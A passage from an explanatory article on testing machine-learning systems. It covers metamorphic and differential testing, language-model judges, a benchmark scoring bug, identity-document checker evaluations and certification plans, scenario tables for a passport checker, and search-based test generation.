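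Weyuker's suggestion of using simple cases still works for some of these systems. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, tested language models that explain the decisions of other AI systems. They used seven small artificial worlds, such as a slippery grid where a step can go in an unintended direction. For each possible move, a program called a model checker calculated the exact probability of eventually reaching the goal. The researchers used these probabilities to grade answers to questions such as which move is best. A model built for reasoning passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized one 70%, while a model with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing. A model that fails these tests probably can't explain decisions in such worlds, but passing is weaker evidence that it can explain decisions in more complicated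 ones.

### Relations between two outputs

Metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, checks how an output changes when the input changes. Terragni's example is a program that squares numbers. A tester who doesn't know the square of 7,319 still knows that −7,319 must give the same result. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

$$R_i(x_1, x_2) \Rightarrow R_o\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

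If the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related by $R_i$, the program's outputs must be related by $R_o$. Once someone has written this relation, a computer can check it on any number of unlabelled inputs. If the relation is valid, a violation means that at least one output is wrong. A valid relation gives an oracle that is complete, because it accepts all correct outputs, but not sound, because it can also accept wrong ones. For example, a program that returns 0 for every number satisfies the relation for squares.

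A tester might state three relations for the passport checker:

- Dimming a genuine passport slightly should not change the verdict.
- Covering half the page should never raise the score.
- Swapping the portrait for another person's should lower the score.

The toy model from earlier illustrates what these relations can detect. Its score depends on whether a photograph looks like a document ($f_1$) and whether it shows signs of forgery ($f_2$). The three versions of the model agree on all passports, but those with $b = 4$ and $b = 2$ accept a photograph of a cat at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose dimming the photograph changes neither feature and a clumsy portrait swap raises $f_2$ from 0 to 1. Covering half the page with blank card halves $f_1$, and we assume it also hides all signs of forgery. The table shows the score before and after each change, including covering the whole page.

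| Photograph and change | $b=4$, $w_1=0$ | $b=2$, $w_1=2$ | $b=-4$, $w_1=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, dimmed | 0.982 → 0.982 | 0.982 → 0.982 | 0.982 → 0.982 |
| Genuine, portrait swapped | 0.982 → 0.018 | 0.982 → 0.018 | 0.982 → 0.018 |
| Genuine, half covered | 0.982 → 0.982 | 0.982 → 0.953 | 0.982 → 0.500 |
| Forged, half covered | 0.018 → 0.982 | 0.018 → 0.953 | 0.018 → 0.500 |
| Forged, fully covered | 0.018 → 0.982 | 0.018 → 0.881 | 0.018 → 0.018 |

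The dimming and portrait relations hold for all three versions, so they don't reveal the problem with the cat. Dimming a photograph of the cat wouldn't help, because a version that accepts the cat accepts it before and after dimming. The covering relation also holds if the tester starts with a genuine passport. If the tester starts with a forged one, half-covering the page violates the relation in every version. Fully covering the page violates it only in the two versions that accept the cat, because blank card and a cat have the same features in this model, $f_1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 0$. The tester can therefore find the failure without thinking of cats, but only with the right relation and the right starting photograph.

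Whether the violation with the half-covered page is a fault depends on what the score means. If the score estimates how likely the visible part is to be genuine, hiding a smudge should raise it. But if it is used to decide who may pass, hiding part of the page must not raise it. Someone has to choose between these meanings, so a metamorphic relation is itself a small piece of specification. A violation of the portrait relation may not be a fault either, because a skilful swap may leave no trace in the photograph. The checker then has no basis for lowering the score unless it can compare the portrait with another copy, such as the one on the passport's chip.

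Relations that look obvious can be wrong. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test based on the idea that adding spaces to the end of a file in YAML, a common format for settings, doesn't change its content. This is false for certain blocks of text, so the test raised a false alarm. The researchers gave ChatGPT an example of the problem and asked it to correct the test, but the correction mostly covered cases like the example.

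*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that people often guess relations or collect them from other sources, so their validity is uncertain. Mathematical optimisation is an exception, because many of its relations can be proved mathematically. For example, adding a restriction to a delivery plan can never lower the minimum cost. There is no similar theory of how a passport checker should respond to dimmer light.

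### Metamorphic tests of language models

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collected 191 relations from 44 papers and tested 36 of them on three older language models, including GPT-4, in about 561,000 tests. In one test, GPT-4 had to say whether one sentence followed from another. It correctly answered that the first sentence neither implied nor ruled out the second, but after a paraphrase it answered that the second did follow.

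On average, the models violated the relations in 18% of tests, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0% to 80%. The researchers examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. *LLMORPH* (2026), a paper on the same testing tool, reports false alarm rates of 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Many false alarms came from changes that altered the input too much. One test was meant to add a harmless spelling mistake to a question about the capital of Chile, but it turned "capital" into "apitpul". Other false alarms came from mistakes in comparing the outputs. When a model had to state how Charles I and Charles II were related, "son" and "successor" were both acceptable, but the comparison treated them as contradictory.

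The models' original answers could also be checked against existing labels. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, and in another 10% the original answer was wrong and the relation was violated. The relations therefore missed almost three quarters of the wrong original answers, often because the model made a similar mistake both times. In a further 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation was violated. Checking labels alone would have missed these violations, although some are false alarms.

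In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid false alarms by deriving 20 types of relation from formal logic. For example, "all birds can fly" means the same as "anything that cannot fly is not a bird", so replacing one with the other shouldn't change which conclusions follow. They ran 3,091 pairs of questions on six models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet violated the relations least often, in 20.8% of pairs, and DeepSeek Reasoner most often, in 29.4%. Replacing meaningful words with abstract symbols caused violations about twice as often as reordering or repeating the given facts.

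GPT-5.2 answered 73.3% of the original questions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. In another 16.4%, it got both versions wrong without violating the relation. Putting worked examples in the instructions reduced its violation rate from 26.8% to 18.6%. The researchers checked 360 violations from all six models and found only five false alarms, far fewer than in the study by Cho and colleagues. The researchers' relations are narrower in scope, however, because they apply only to questions that can be translated into formal logic.

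### Comparing systems and checking rules

Differential testing gives the same input to two systems and looks for disagreements. It needs no labels, and a person has to examine only the inputs on which the systems differ. It works best when the systems make different mistakes. Suppose two passport classifiers each accept 2% of photographs that don't show passports. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on 3.92% of these photographs and both accept 0.04%, so a comparison reveals nearly all the mistakes. The comparison would reveal no mistakes if both classifiers wrongly accepted exactly the same photographs.

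In the toy model, comparing the versions with $b = 4$ and $b = -4$ reveals the mistake about the cat, but comparing those with $b = 4$ and $b = 2$ doesn't, because both accept it. Real classifiers trained on the same photographs may also share mistakes. It is better to compare the classifier with a system that works differently, such as the conventional program that reads the machine-readable zone. That program rejects the cat, and because the two systems disagree, the photograph goes to a person. Zhao and colleagues point out that a trustworthy second implementation can give precise verdicts, but that many projects don't have one.

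A tester can also state properties that must hold for every output. For example, the checker's score must lie between 0 and 1, and the gate must never open unless the check digits are correct. The second rule stops the plain photograph of a cat, but not the photograph with two valid printed lines. These rules need no reference answer, so testers can also check them on real traffic after testing ends.

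CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for programs that process language, combined several of these ideas. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, like dimming the passport. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Testers list the abilities a program needs, such as handling negation, and consider each type of test for each ability. In a small study, practitioners who used CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. However, testers still have to think of the abilities themselves, including, for the passport checker, recognising things that are not documents.

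### Language models as judges

For open-ended replies, developers now often use a language model as the judge. They give it the question, the reply and a description of what counts as good, and it returns a verdict or a score. This is much cheaper than paying people to judge, but the judge is also a learned model and makes its own mistakes.

In the logic study, for example, GPT-5.4 checked the 360 violations for rewritten questions that might have changed meaning, and flagged 54. People examined those 54 and confirmed only four, so about 93% of GPT-5.4's warnings were wrong. Because they examined only the flagged questions, the five false alarms reported earlier don't include any changes of meaning that GPT-5.4 missed.

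A judge can be much more reliable on an easier question. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) tested whether a language model could tell when an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, had stopped making progress. The model gave usable verdicts on 210 of 212 recorded sessions, and 98.1% of those verdicts agreed with a mechanical rule. But the rule looked for at least five almost empty replies in a row, which are easy to recognise, and half the sessions had been chosen because they met it. The result is little evidence of how well the same judge would handle a misleading but fluent explanation.

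Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a measured error rate. Let $p$ be the true share of bad replies, $t$ the share of bad replies that the judge flags and $e$ the share of good replies that it flags by mistake. The judge then flags a share

$$q = p\,t + (1-p)\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-e}{t-e}$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are bad, and the judge flags 80% of bad replies and 5% of good ones. It flags 16 bad replies and 49 good ones, so the error rate appears to be 6.5% instead of 2%. If the developer knows $t$ and $e$, the formula recovers the true figure: $(0.065 - 0.05)/(0.8 - 0.05) = 0.02$. To estimate $t$ and $e$, people have to label a sample of replies, including some that the judge passed. The estimates may not hold for a new model that makes different kinds of mistakes.

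Testers can apply metamorphic relations to the judge too. If the judge ranks reply A above reply B, it should still do so when the tester presents them in the opposite order.

### Faults in the oracle itself

An oracle that is an ordinary program can also contain bugs, and these can affect every score it produces. Chen examined τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Its scoring program compares the final state of a database with the state a reference solution would produce, and checks whether the agent's replies contain required text.

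To find out whether tests would detect a faulty oracle, Chen put seven kinds of fault into the scoring program, such as passing every agent, ignoring the database, or letting the order of the sessions affect the verdict. Chen tried 21 faulty versions in the shop, the airline and a small artificial setting, which gave 63 combinations. Separate probes could distinguish the faulty program from the original in 57 of them.

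Chen then ran eight checks. Five tested properties, such as the requirement that scoring a session must not change the database. The other three used known answers, so an agent that did nothing had to fail and the reference solution had to pass. The checks caught 54 of the 57 combinations. All three misses involved the same fault, a scoring program that suppressed its own error messages. The error-handling check relied on visible errors, and when none appeared, it reported "not applicable".

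A real fault had much larger consequences. τ-bench's scoring program works out the right final state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution, then leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the first score, because the program records the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's own software scored each session again after it ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself, and an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check. Other users of the benchmark had already reported this side effect, and Chen measured its effect on the scores.

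Chen repeated the recorded actions from 4,320 sessions on a clean database and scored them again. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 sessions changed from pass to fail, and none changed the other way. The drop ranged from 24.0 to 33.6 percentage points across four agents and moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third. The benchmark's own software uses only the first score, so this error came from combining two programs that each seemed to work.

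The actions could be repeated because the sessions recorded them in full and the database could be reset. Chen couldn't validate the checks on another benchmark, because its records lacked the information needed to reconstruct the right final state.

τ-bench's own scoring program has another fault, which was not one of the seven kinds that Chen injected. The program accepts a required number even when it appears inside a longer one, so an agent that replies 500 can pass when the answer is 50. Chen's rescoring kept this rule, so even the 65.5% may be too high. None of the eight checks detected the fault, because none included an answer that was almost right.

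The same limit applies to metamorphic relations, fixed properties and judges' instructions, which catch only violations of something a person thought to state. Differential testing requires less foresight about the particular mistake, but someone still has to decide that the two systems should agree. Language models may help people think of more requirements. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, reports that researchers already use the models to propose relations from documentation and program code. A person still has to decide whether a proposed relation is a real requirement, and the documentation may lack a rule about blank pages for the same reason the tests did.

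## What would a test plan for a passport checker look like?

A test plan lists the situations in which testers will try a system and the responses they will accept in each. Governments and industry groups have such plans for software that checks identity documents. These plans cover many kinds of forgery but include hardly any inputs that aren't documents.

### Seven document checkers in a government test

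In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven programs that decide from smartphone photographs whether an identity document is genuine. The test was one track of its Remote Identity Validation Rally, held at the Maryland Test Facility. DHS set a threshold and a stricter goal for both the false accept rate (the share of fraudulent documents that a program accepts) and the false reject rate (the share of genuine documents that it refuses).

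Only one of the seven programs met the goal for false accepts, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. Five missed even the threshold for false accepts, and four missed the threshold for false rejects. Microblink (2026), whose program met the goal, gives the threshold as 10%.

Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* gives exact rates for two of the programs. The last two columns of the table apply them to an imaginary 100,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 have fraudulent documents.

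| Program | False accept rate | False reject rate | Fraudulent documents accepted | Genuine documents refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% | 9 | 3,119 |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% | 138 | 594 |

Incode's program would accept 129 more fraudulent documents, and Microblink's would refuse about 2,500 more genuine ones. With this mixture of applicants, Microblink's program is the better choice if accepting one fraudulent document is worse than wrongly refusing about 20 people. If only one applicant in 10,000 had a fraudulent document, accepting one would have to be worse than wrongly refusing close to 2,000 people. Part of the difference between the programs may come from their settings, because a stricter setting accepts fewer fraudulent documents but refuses more genuine ones. But Microblink reports that the evaluation also found its program the best at telling genuine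 documents from fraudulent ones, which settings alone would not explain.

Another program refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones. It was therefore over three times as likely to accept a fraudulent document as a genuine one. The published rates don't show why this happened, but testers who had tried only forgeries would have missed the larger problem, which was that the program refused almost all genuine documents.

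*Inside DHS's RIVR* (Singal, 2026) describes how DHS independently measured the error rates using genuine and counterfeit documents. Accounts of the sample differ. Biometric Update describes documents from Maryland and California, with fraudulent ones supplied through a laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, the department's investigative branch. Microblink reports more than 2,000 genuine documents from 23 states and Washington DC, and thousands of fraudulent ones. Both accounts could be right if volunteers in Maryland and California brought documents issued by many states. Incode mentions volunteers in those two states, but for another track of the Rally, in which programs compared selfies with document portraits.

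The difference matters because we could learn little about the other designs from a rate measured on two states' licences. Even the larger sample is American, so neither version shows how well the programs handle a passport from a small country.

### Forgeries unlike the training examples

A checker's results also depend on whether its developers had examples of the kind of forgery being tested. New kinds have become cheap to make. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* describes OnlyFake, an underground service that sold realistic fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 AI-generated documents.

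The survey also tested publicly available models on synthetic identity cards that they had not been trained on. Even the best model accepted more than 25% of the fakes at a setting meant to favour security. The figure isn't comparable with the Rally's because these weren't commercial checkers, but it shows that a strict setting can still leave a high false accept rate when the fakes are unfamiliar.

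The survey reports this result as an "attack presentation classification error rate" (APCER), which is the false accept rate for attacks in which someone holds a fake up to a camera. The matching false reject rate for real people is the "bona fide presentation classification error rate" (BPCER). Under the international standard for these tests, testers calculate the APCER separately for each type of attack and report the worst one, so a good average can't hide a type of attack that always works. Biometric Update reports that, in the Rally's track for detecting fake faces, a program from Identy.io stopped every fake face (an APCER of 0%) but refused 6% of real people (the BPCER). The BPCER narrowly missed the 5% threshold.

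A face printed on a T-shirt is a stranger example of an unfamiliar attack. For *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022), Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues printed faces on 100 T-shirts and collected 1,608 images of people wearing them. The shirts could fool face recognition systems. Some leading detectors of fake faces, trained on popular collections of attacks such as printed photographs and replayed videos, did not reliably detect them. The researchers then built one detector from genuine images only, which flags anything unusual, and another that looks for differences in depth. The two worked well together. But the researchers already knew about the T-shirts when they chose these methods, and the depth detector may miss an unfamiliar attack that doesn't look flat.

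*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that DHS is adding AI-generated documents to its own tests. A test plan that covered only the common forgeries of 2025 would already be incomplete.

### What a certification test includes

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, has drafted a detailed plan for certifying document checkers. *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) describes its pass marks as examples that need further discussion. Accredited laboratories would run the tests, and companies seeking certification would not see the test images beforehand.

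The plan has two main parts. In the digital test, the laboratory feeds image files directly to the program. In the physical test, volunteers photograph their own documents with ordinary phones, tablets or computers, and the laboratory also presents physical fakes. To pass the digital test, a program must keep both error rates below 10%, with a margin to account for the limited number of images.

The plan groups fakes into "species", each made by a common production method. It also ranks them by how much skill they require.

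| Level | Typical fake | Minimum share of fakes | Minimum number of species |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Simple fabrication, expired or sample document, new photo glued over the old one | 30% | 10 |
| B | Counterfeit with the wrong security features, edits made with professional software | 30% | 10 |
| C | Expert copy, new photo inserted under the security features | 10% | 1 |
| D | State-level counterfeit, cloned or altered chip | not tested | none |

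The limit on false accepts applies to each species as well as to the whole set. Suppose a laboratory uses the minimum of 21 species, with equally many images of each, and a program accepts every fake from one species and none from the others. Its overall false accept rate is 4.8%, below the 10% limit, but it fails the test because it exceeds the limit for that species.

The physical test is stricter about fakes. The laboratory presents each fake five times, and the program must never classify it as authentic. The program may classify it as fraudulent or unreadable, or send it to a person.

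The FIDO Alliance leaves out a good deal:

- **Injected images.** An attacker can bypass the camera and send a file straight to the server. The digital test also bypasses the camera, but only to find out whether the program recognises a fake in the image. A separate set of requirements is to cover injection.
- **Swapped documents.** Someone could show the front of one card and the back of another.
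- **Misuse.** The plan defines this as simple misuse of the system, which need not be malicious or even intentional.
- **Most copies of genuine documents.** The digital test counts a scan of a genuine passport as genuine and excludes a photograph of a photocopy from the genuine set. The physical test, however, treats a photocopy that someone passes off as the original as a fake.

The digital test also uses unusually good images. They must have a resolution of at least 300 dots per inch and be cropped consistently, and the document must be undamaged with nothing covering it. Glare and blur are allowed only as part of an attack. A worn passport photographed under a kitchen lamp can therefore appear only in the physical test, and only if a volunteer owns one.

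### Where a picture of a cat would fall

The plan has no category for pictures that don't show a document. It defines an inauthentic document as a fabricated or altered identity document, so a photograph of a cat doesn't count as one. The closest category is misuse, which the plan excludes.

The plan calls it a "failure to acquire" when the checker detects that no document is present. If this happens with a fake, the laboratory scores it as a correct rejection in the digital test but not in the physical test. The digital rule makes sense for a border gate, which stays shut whether the checker rejects a document or fails to acquire one, but it also gives a program full marks when a fake merely makes it crash.

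If the checker accepts a photograph of a cat, neither error rate changes. The false accept rate is the share of fake documents it accepts, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine documents it refuses. The photograph belongs to neither group, so a program could accept every photograph of an animal and still be certified.

Nobody is likely to find out, because another rule limits the digital test to images that meet the company's own description of the documents and images its program supports. This is fair to the company, which has never promised to handle anything else, but travellers and attackers may present things outside that description. The plan does include "fantasy" documents from countries that don't exist, so it covers some absurd inputs, but only ones that look like documents.

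### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Engineers who work on driver assistance face the same difficulty with strange situations on the road. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with harm that a vehicle causes although no part of it has failed. A camera may work exactly as designed and still not recognise an overturned lorry. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the passport checker, they might look like this:

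| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A genuine passport in good light, which the checker accepts | A library card photographed upside down, which the checker would refuse, though nobody has tried it |
| **Unsafe** | A skilled portrait swap that testers know the checker misses | A cat that the checker would accept, before anyone has shown it one |

When a tester tries the cat, an unknown scenario becomes known, but the checker is no safer. To make it safer, the developer can retrain the model, add a rule or restrict where people may use the checker. The aim of the standard is to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable, since nobody can prove that testers have found them all.

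Repeating familiar tests does little to uncover unknown scenarios. Testers find new scenarios by questioning assumptions, combining conditions in unusual ways and studying incidents elsewhere. The video-game trick from July 2025, for example, became a known scenario for every face check once the news reported it.

Scenarios can also become less safe over time. Retraining has side effects, so a scenario is "known safe" only for the version that the testers tried. A known but rare danger can also become common without any change to the checker. For example, a portrait swap that once required a skilled forger may now require only a $15 payment.

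The four areas help organise the work, but testers cannot directly measure their sizes. An unknown scenario may be rare and harmless, or it may let anybody through the gate. Testers therefore learn little about the remaining risk from counting scenarios unless they also estimate how often each will occur and how much harm it would do.

### Listing and combining the operating conditions

A system's operating conditions are the situations it is meant to handle. For a driving system, they include road types, speeds and weather. For the passport checker, they include countries, passport designs, the state of the page, lighting, cameras and passport holders.

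Researchers already vary some of these conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) compares detectors of fake faces across three smartphones and several ways of taking the picture, because nobody can control the light in a user's home. The FIDO Alliance requires testing on at least two devices of each kind and platform that a company supports, under a range of light typical of homes and offices.

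A good test plan checks that the passport checker gives the right answer within its operating conditions and that, outside them, it detects that it can't judge the image, or at least refuses to give an answer. Certification tests concentrate on the operating conditions, where companies have made promises.

Conditions also interact. Suppose the testers choose four, with three values each:

- light: daylight, dim or flash
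- page: new, worn or in a plastic sleeve
- phone: old, mid-range or new
- position: flat, tilted or upside down

That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Pairwise testing requires only that every two values of different conditions appear together at least once. There are 54 such pairs, each test covers six, and nine tests are enough:

| Test | Light | Page | Phone | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
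| 1 | daylight | new | old | flat |
| 2 | daylight | worn | mid-range | tilted |
| 3 | daylight | sleeve | new | upside down |
| 4 | dim | new | mid-range | upside down |
| 5 | dim | worn | new | flat |
| 6 | dim | sleeve | old | tilted |
| 7 | flash | new | new | tilted |
| 8 | flash | worn | old | upside down |
| 9 | flash | sleeve | mid-range | flat |

If the flash reflects off the plastic sleeve and hides the portrait, test 9 has a good chance of revealing the problem. The tests in the table can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together. Suppose an old phone produces grainy pictures in dim light, and the model mistakes the grain on a worn page for tampering. Tests 5, 6 and 8 each contain two of these three values, but no test contains all three. Covering every combination of three values takes 27 tests.

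The earlier finding that most software failures depend on only a few conditions gives this method some support, but that finding came from conventional programs. Photographs also vary in many ways that the table doesn't list, so testers should photograph many different passports under the conditions in each row.

The same conditions apply to forgeries, but the testers also need a control, a genuine passport in the same light on the same phone. If the checker refuses a forged passport in dim light, the cause may be the light rather than the forgery. If it refuses the genuine passport too, the testers can't tell from the result whether it can detect forgeries. For the same reason, each refused date in the conventional checker's tests had exactly one fault.

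Pairwise testing finds unusual combinations, but only of values that somebody wrote down. A cat will never appear in the tests unless the list includes the condition "object in front of the camera", with values such as "passport", "other document" and "no document". Adding this condition takes one line, but somebody first has to notice that the rest of the list was written assuming a passport is present.

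### Genuine people whom the checker refuses

In December 2016, Reuters reported that New Zealand's online passport system had rejected a photograph of Richard Lee, a man of Asian descent. The error message stated that his eyes were closed, although they were open. A government spokesman called the message generic and said that the system rejected up to 20% of photographs submitted online, for various reasons. Lee eventually got his passport renewed.

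That system checked photographs for new passports, but a checker that examines the portrait in a passport could make the same mistake. Testers can easily identify this mistake, because anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the eyes are open. The testers needed enough photographs of people with differently shaped eyes, and a reason to examine refusals separately for each group.

An overall false reject rate can hide such a problem. If a checker refuses 3.15% of genuine applicants, as Microblink's program did in the Rally, it might be refusing about 3% of every group, or 2% of a group that makes up 95 in every 100 applicants and 25% of everyone else. The FIDO Alliance requires volunteers who represent the intended market in age and gender, but its rule on the test population doesn't mention skin colour or ethnic background.

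Allowing repeated attempts can also hide refusals. In the FIDO Alliance's physical test, a company may allow up to five attempts per session, and the laboratory records a false reject only if the whole session fails. If a checker refused 30% of genuine attempts at random, 30% of travellers would have to try again, but with five attempts allowed, only 0.24% of sessions would be recorded as false rejects.

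Testers should record how many attempts each person needed and whether the message they saw was useful. For example, "Open your eyes" doesn't help someone whose eyes are already open. That person needs a way to reach an officer, and testers should check that it works.

### Fifteen scenarios

A tester can find scenarios by following a photograph through the system and writing down what each step assumes. These assumptions include that the person holding the passport is its owner, the object is a passport, the camera is pointing at the object itself, the page is fully visible, and the picture comes from the camera. The tester can then write tests that break each assumption. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* applies a similar idea to attackers, who may interfere at the camera, with the image stream, or later with the score, the stored records or the reply.

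The table starts with ordinary cases and becomes stranger. "Refer" means sending the case to an officer.

| Scenario | Assumption it attacks | Acceptable response | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New genuine passport, flat, in daylight | The basic task works | Accept | Laboratory has confirmed that the passport is genuine |
| Genuine passport with a worn page and a lifted corner | Genuine passports look clean | Accept or refer | Chip's digital signature, or an expert's examination |
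| Genuine passport in a plastic sleeve, with flash covering the portrait | The whole page is visible | Ask for a new photograph | Fixed rule: no acceptance without a visible portrait |
| Genuine portrait of a person with narrow eyes | All faces resemble those in the training data | Accept, or refer after one retry | A person looks, and testers compare refusal rates between groups |
| Genuine passport in a design issued last month | The training data contain every design | Accept or refer | Sample supplied by the issuing country |
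| Genuine passport that expired yesterday | Genuine means valid | Refuse, with the expiry date as the reason | Date in the machine-readable zone |
| Genuine passport with another portrait glued on | Forgery leaves signs that the camera can pick up | Refuse or refer | Tester made the alteration |
| AI-generated image of a passport, printed on card | Fakes have flaws in their print or layout | Refuse or refer | Tester made the image |
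| Genuine passport shown on a phone screen | A picture of a passport means the passport is there | Refuse, or ask for the passport itself | Tester knows what was in front of the camera |
| Well-made passport from an invented country | Every convincing passport has an issuer | Refuse | Official list of country codes |
| Two passports side by side | Each photograph contains one document | Ask for a new photograph | Fixed rule: never combine data from two documents |
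| Library card | Anything that resembles a document is a passport | Refuse as "not a passport" | Anyone can tell |
| Blank sheet of paper | The absence of forgery signs is good news | Refuse as "no document found" | Anyone can tell |
| Cat | The object is a document | Refuse as "no document found" | Anyone can tell |
| Cat above two printed lines with valid check digits | Valid text means that there is a passport around it | Refuse or refer | Anyone can tell |

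Most rows need more possible outcomes than "accept" and "refuse". If a checker refuses the cat but labels it a forged passport, testers should record the wrong label as a separate error, because neither the false accept rate nor the false reject rate includes it.

The middle rows of the table are the hardest to judge. Testers can see at a glance how the checker should respond to the absurd rows, and they know which documents are fake because they made them, but they have to judge whether the worn passport is genuine. The FIDO Alliance has laboratories check volunteers' documents by hand as far as possible. The Rally's organisers used government equipment that examines documents under several kinds of light, according to Microblink. If a skilled forgery were mislabelled as genuine, a checker that refused it would be marked wrong. Where no reliable label exists, testers can still compare the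 checker's results for two photographs of the same passport, for example with and without the sleeve.

Each row also represents a family of similar inputs. A checker that refuses one cat might accept a dog or a hand over the lens. Testers can vary the object, the background and the light, and spend more time on any family in which a score comes close to the threshold. They should record the score as well as the verdict, because a cat refused at 0.49 when the threshold is 0.5 was nearly accepted.

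The AI-generated passport deserves more effort than most rows, since criminals already sell such documents and one success could do serious harm. Fraudsters are unlikely to submit a photo of a cat, but that test takes a minute and needs no forged document. A failure would also show that the checker doesn't confirm a document is present before judging it, in which case a photo of a wall would probably be worth testing too.

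### What the testing standards add

Testers can base such a plan on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, a 2025 technical specification that explains how to apply the general ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. Under those standards, testers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each problem is, and choose their tests accordingly. This risk-based approach suits the scenario table, but it produces no tests for risks that nobody has identified.

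The certification scheme behind the testers' basic syllabus also has a syllabus for AI testing. Its 2021 version includes pairwise testing, comparisons between two systems, metamorphic testing, and exploratory testing, in which testers use the result of each test to design the next. Of these, exploratory testing depends least on a complete plan. For example, a tester who learns that the checker accepted a blank sheet can try a napkin next, and then an object that isn't made of paper.

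The syllabus also describes testing the input data and the trained model separately before testing the complete system. For the passport checker, testers could begin the data test by counting the training photographs that show no document. If there are none, they could anticipate the problem with the cat before running the model.

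## Can automated search find failures that testers did not imagine?

A search program generates inputs, runs the system on them and uses the results to select the next ones, so testers don't have to imagine each input as they do when writing a list of scenarios. They still have to choose what kinds of input the program can generate and how it detects a failure, and these two choices explain most of what such programs miss.

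### Fuzzing ordinary programs

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs, often made by changing valid ones at random. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input runs. It repeats a short loop:

1. Pick a saved input and change it slightly.
2. Run the program on the changed input.
3. Report the input if the program crashes or hangs.
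4. Save the input if it made the program run code that no earlier input had reached.

Saving inputs that run new code makes the search much faster. Suppose a passport reader crashes on any line that begins with P<GB, and it compares these characters one at a time, with separate code after each match. With 37 possible characters, a random line begins this way about once in 37<sup>4</sup>, or 1.9 million, tries. A fuzzer that replaces one random character of a 44-character line gets the first character right about once in 44 × 37 = 1,628 tries. It saves that line, because the program ran new code, and continues from there. It gets all four characters right in about 6,500 tries on average, without being given any information about passports.

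A crash is almost always a fault, whatever the input was. This makes it an easy signal, because the tester doesn't need an expected result.

A learned model gives no such signal. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) points out that a trained network produces an output for any list of numbers, even one that makes no sense as an input. The model also runs the same lines of code on an image of a passport as on an image of a cat. The search therefore needs other signals to replace crashes and newly reached code.

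### Searching for the point where a classifier fails

Search-based test generation scores each input by how close it brings the system to failing, instead of checking for a crash. The program changes the inputs at random, keeps those with the best scores and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues evolved their fooling images this way, using the classifier's confidence as the score to increase.

Riccio and Tonella's program, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar inputs, of which the system handles one correctly and the other wrongly. For handwritten digits, it converts each image into a set of curves and moves the points that define them, so the results still look like pen strokes. It measures closeness to failure by comparing the classifier's confidence in the right digit with its highest confidence in any other:

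$$e(x) = p_{\text{right}}(x) - \max_{\text{other}}\, p_{\text{other}}(x)$$

If the classifier gives an image of a 5 a score of 0.7 for "5" and 0.2 for "6", then $e = 0.7 - 0.2 = 0.5$. A misclassified image has a negative $e$. DeepJanus multiplies the $e$ values of a pair of images and searches for pairs with a small product. If the product is negative, the classifier got one image right and the other wrong, so its behaviour changes somewhere between them.

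A second score keeps the search from finding the same failure repeatedly. It is a pair's distance from the nearest saved pair, minus a constant times the distance between the pair's two images. A high score means the pair is new and its two images are alike. In early experiments without the reward for new pairs, the search got stuck in a tiny part of the boundary.

A run starts with digits that the classifier gets right. DeepJanus pairs each digit with an altered copy. It then rates the pairs, selects the best and alters them again, and replaces some of the worst with new ones. For the digits, it repeated these steps 4,000 times with 100 pairs.

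The researchers tested two versions of a digit classifier, one 99.11% accurate and one 84.34%. They showed people 90 images that each version had misclassified. People recognised the intended digit in 69 of the better classifier's images and 82 of the worse one's, and were much less sure of their correct answers for the better classifier's images. So the better classifier tended to fail on digits that people also found hard.

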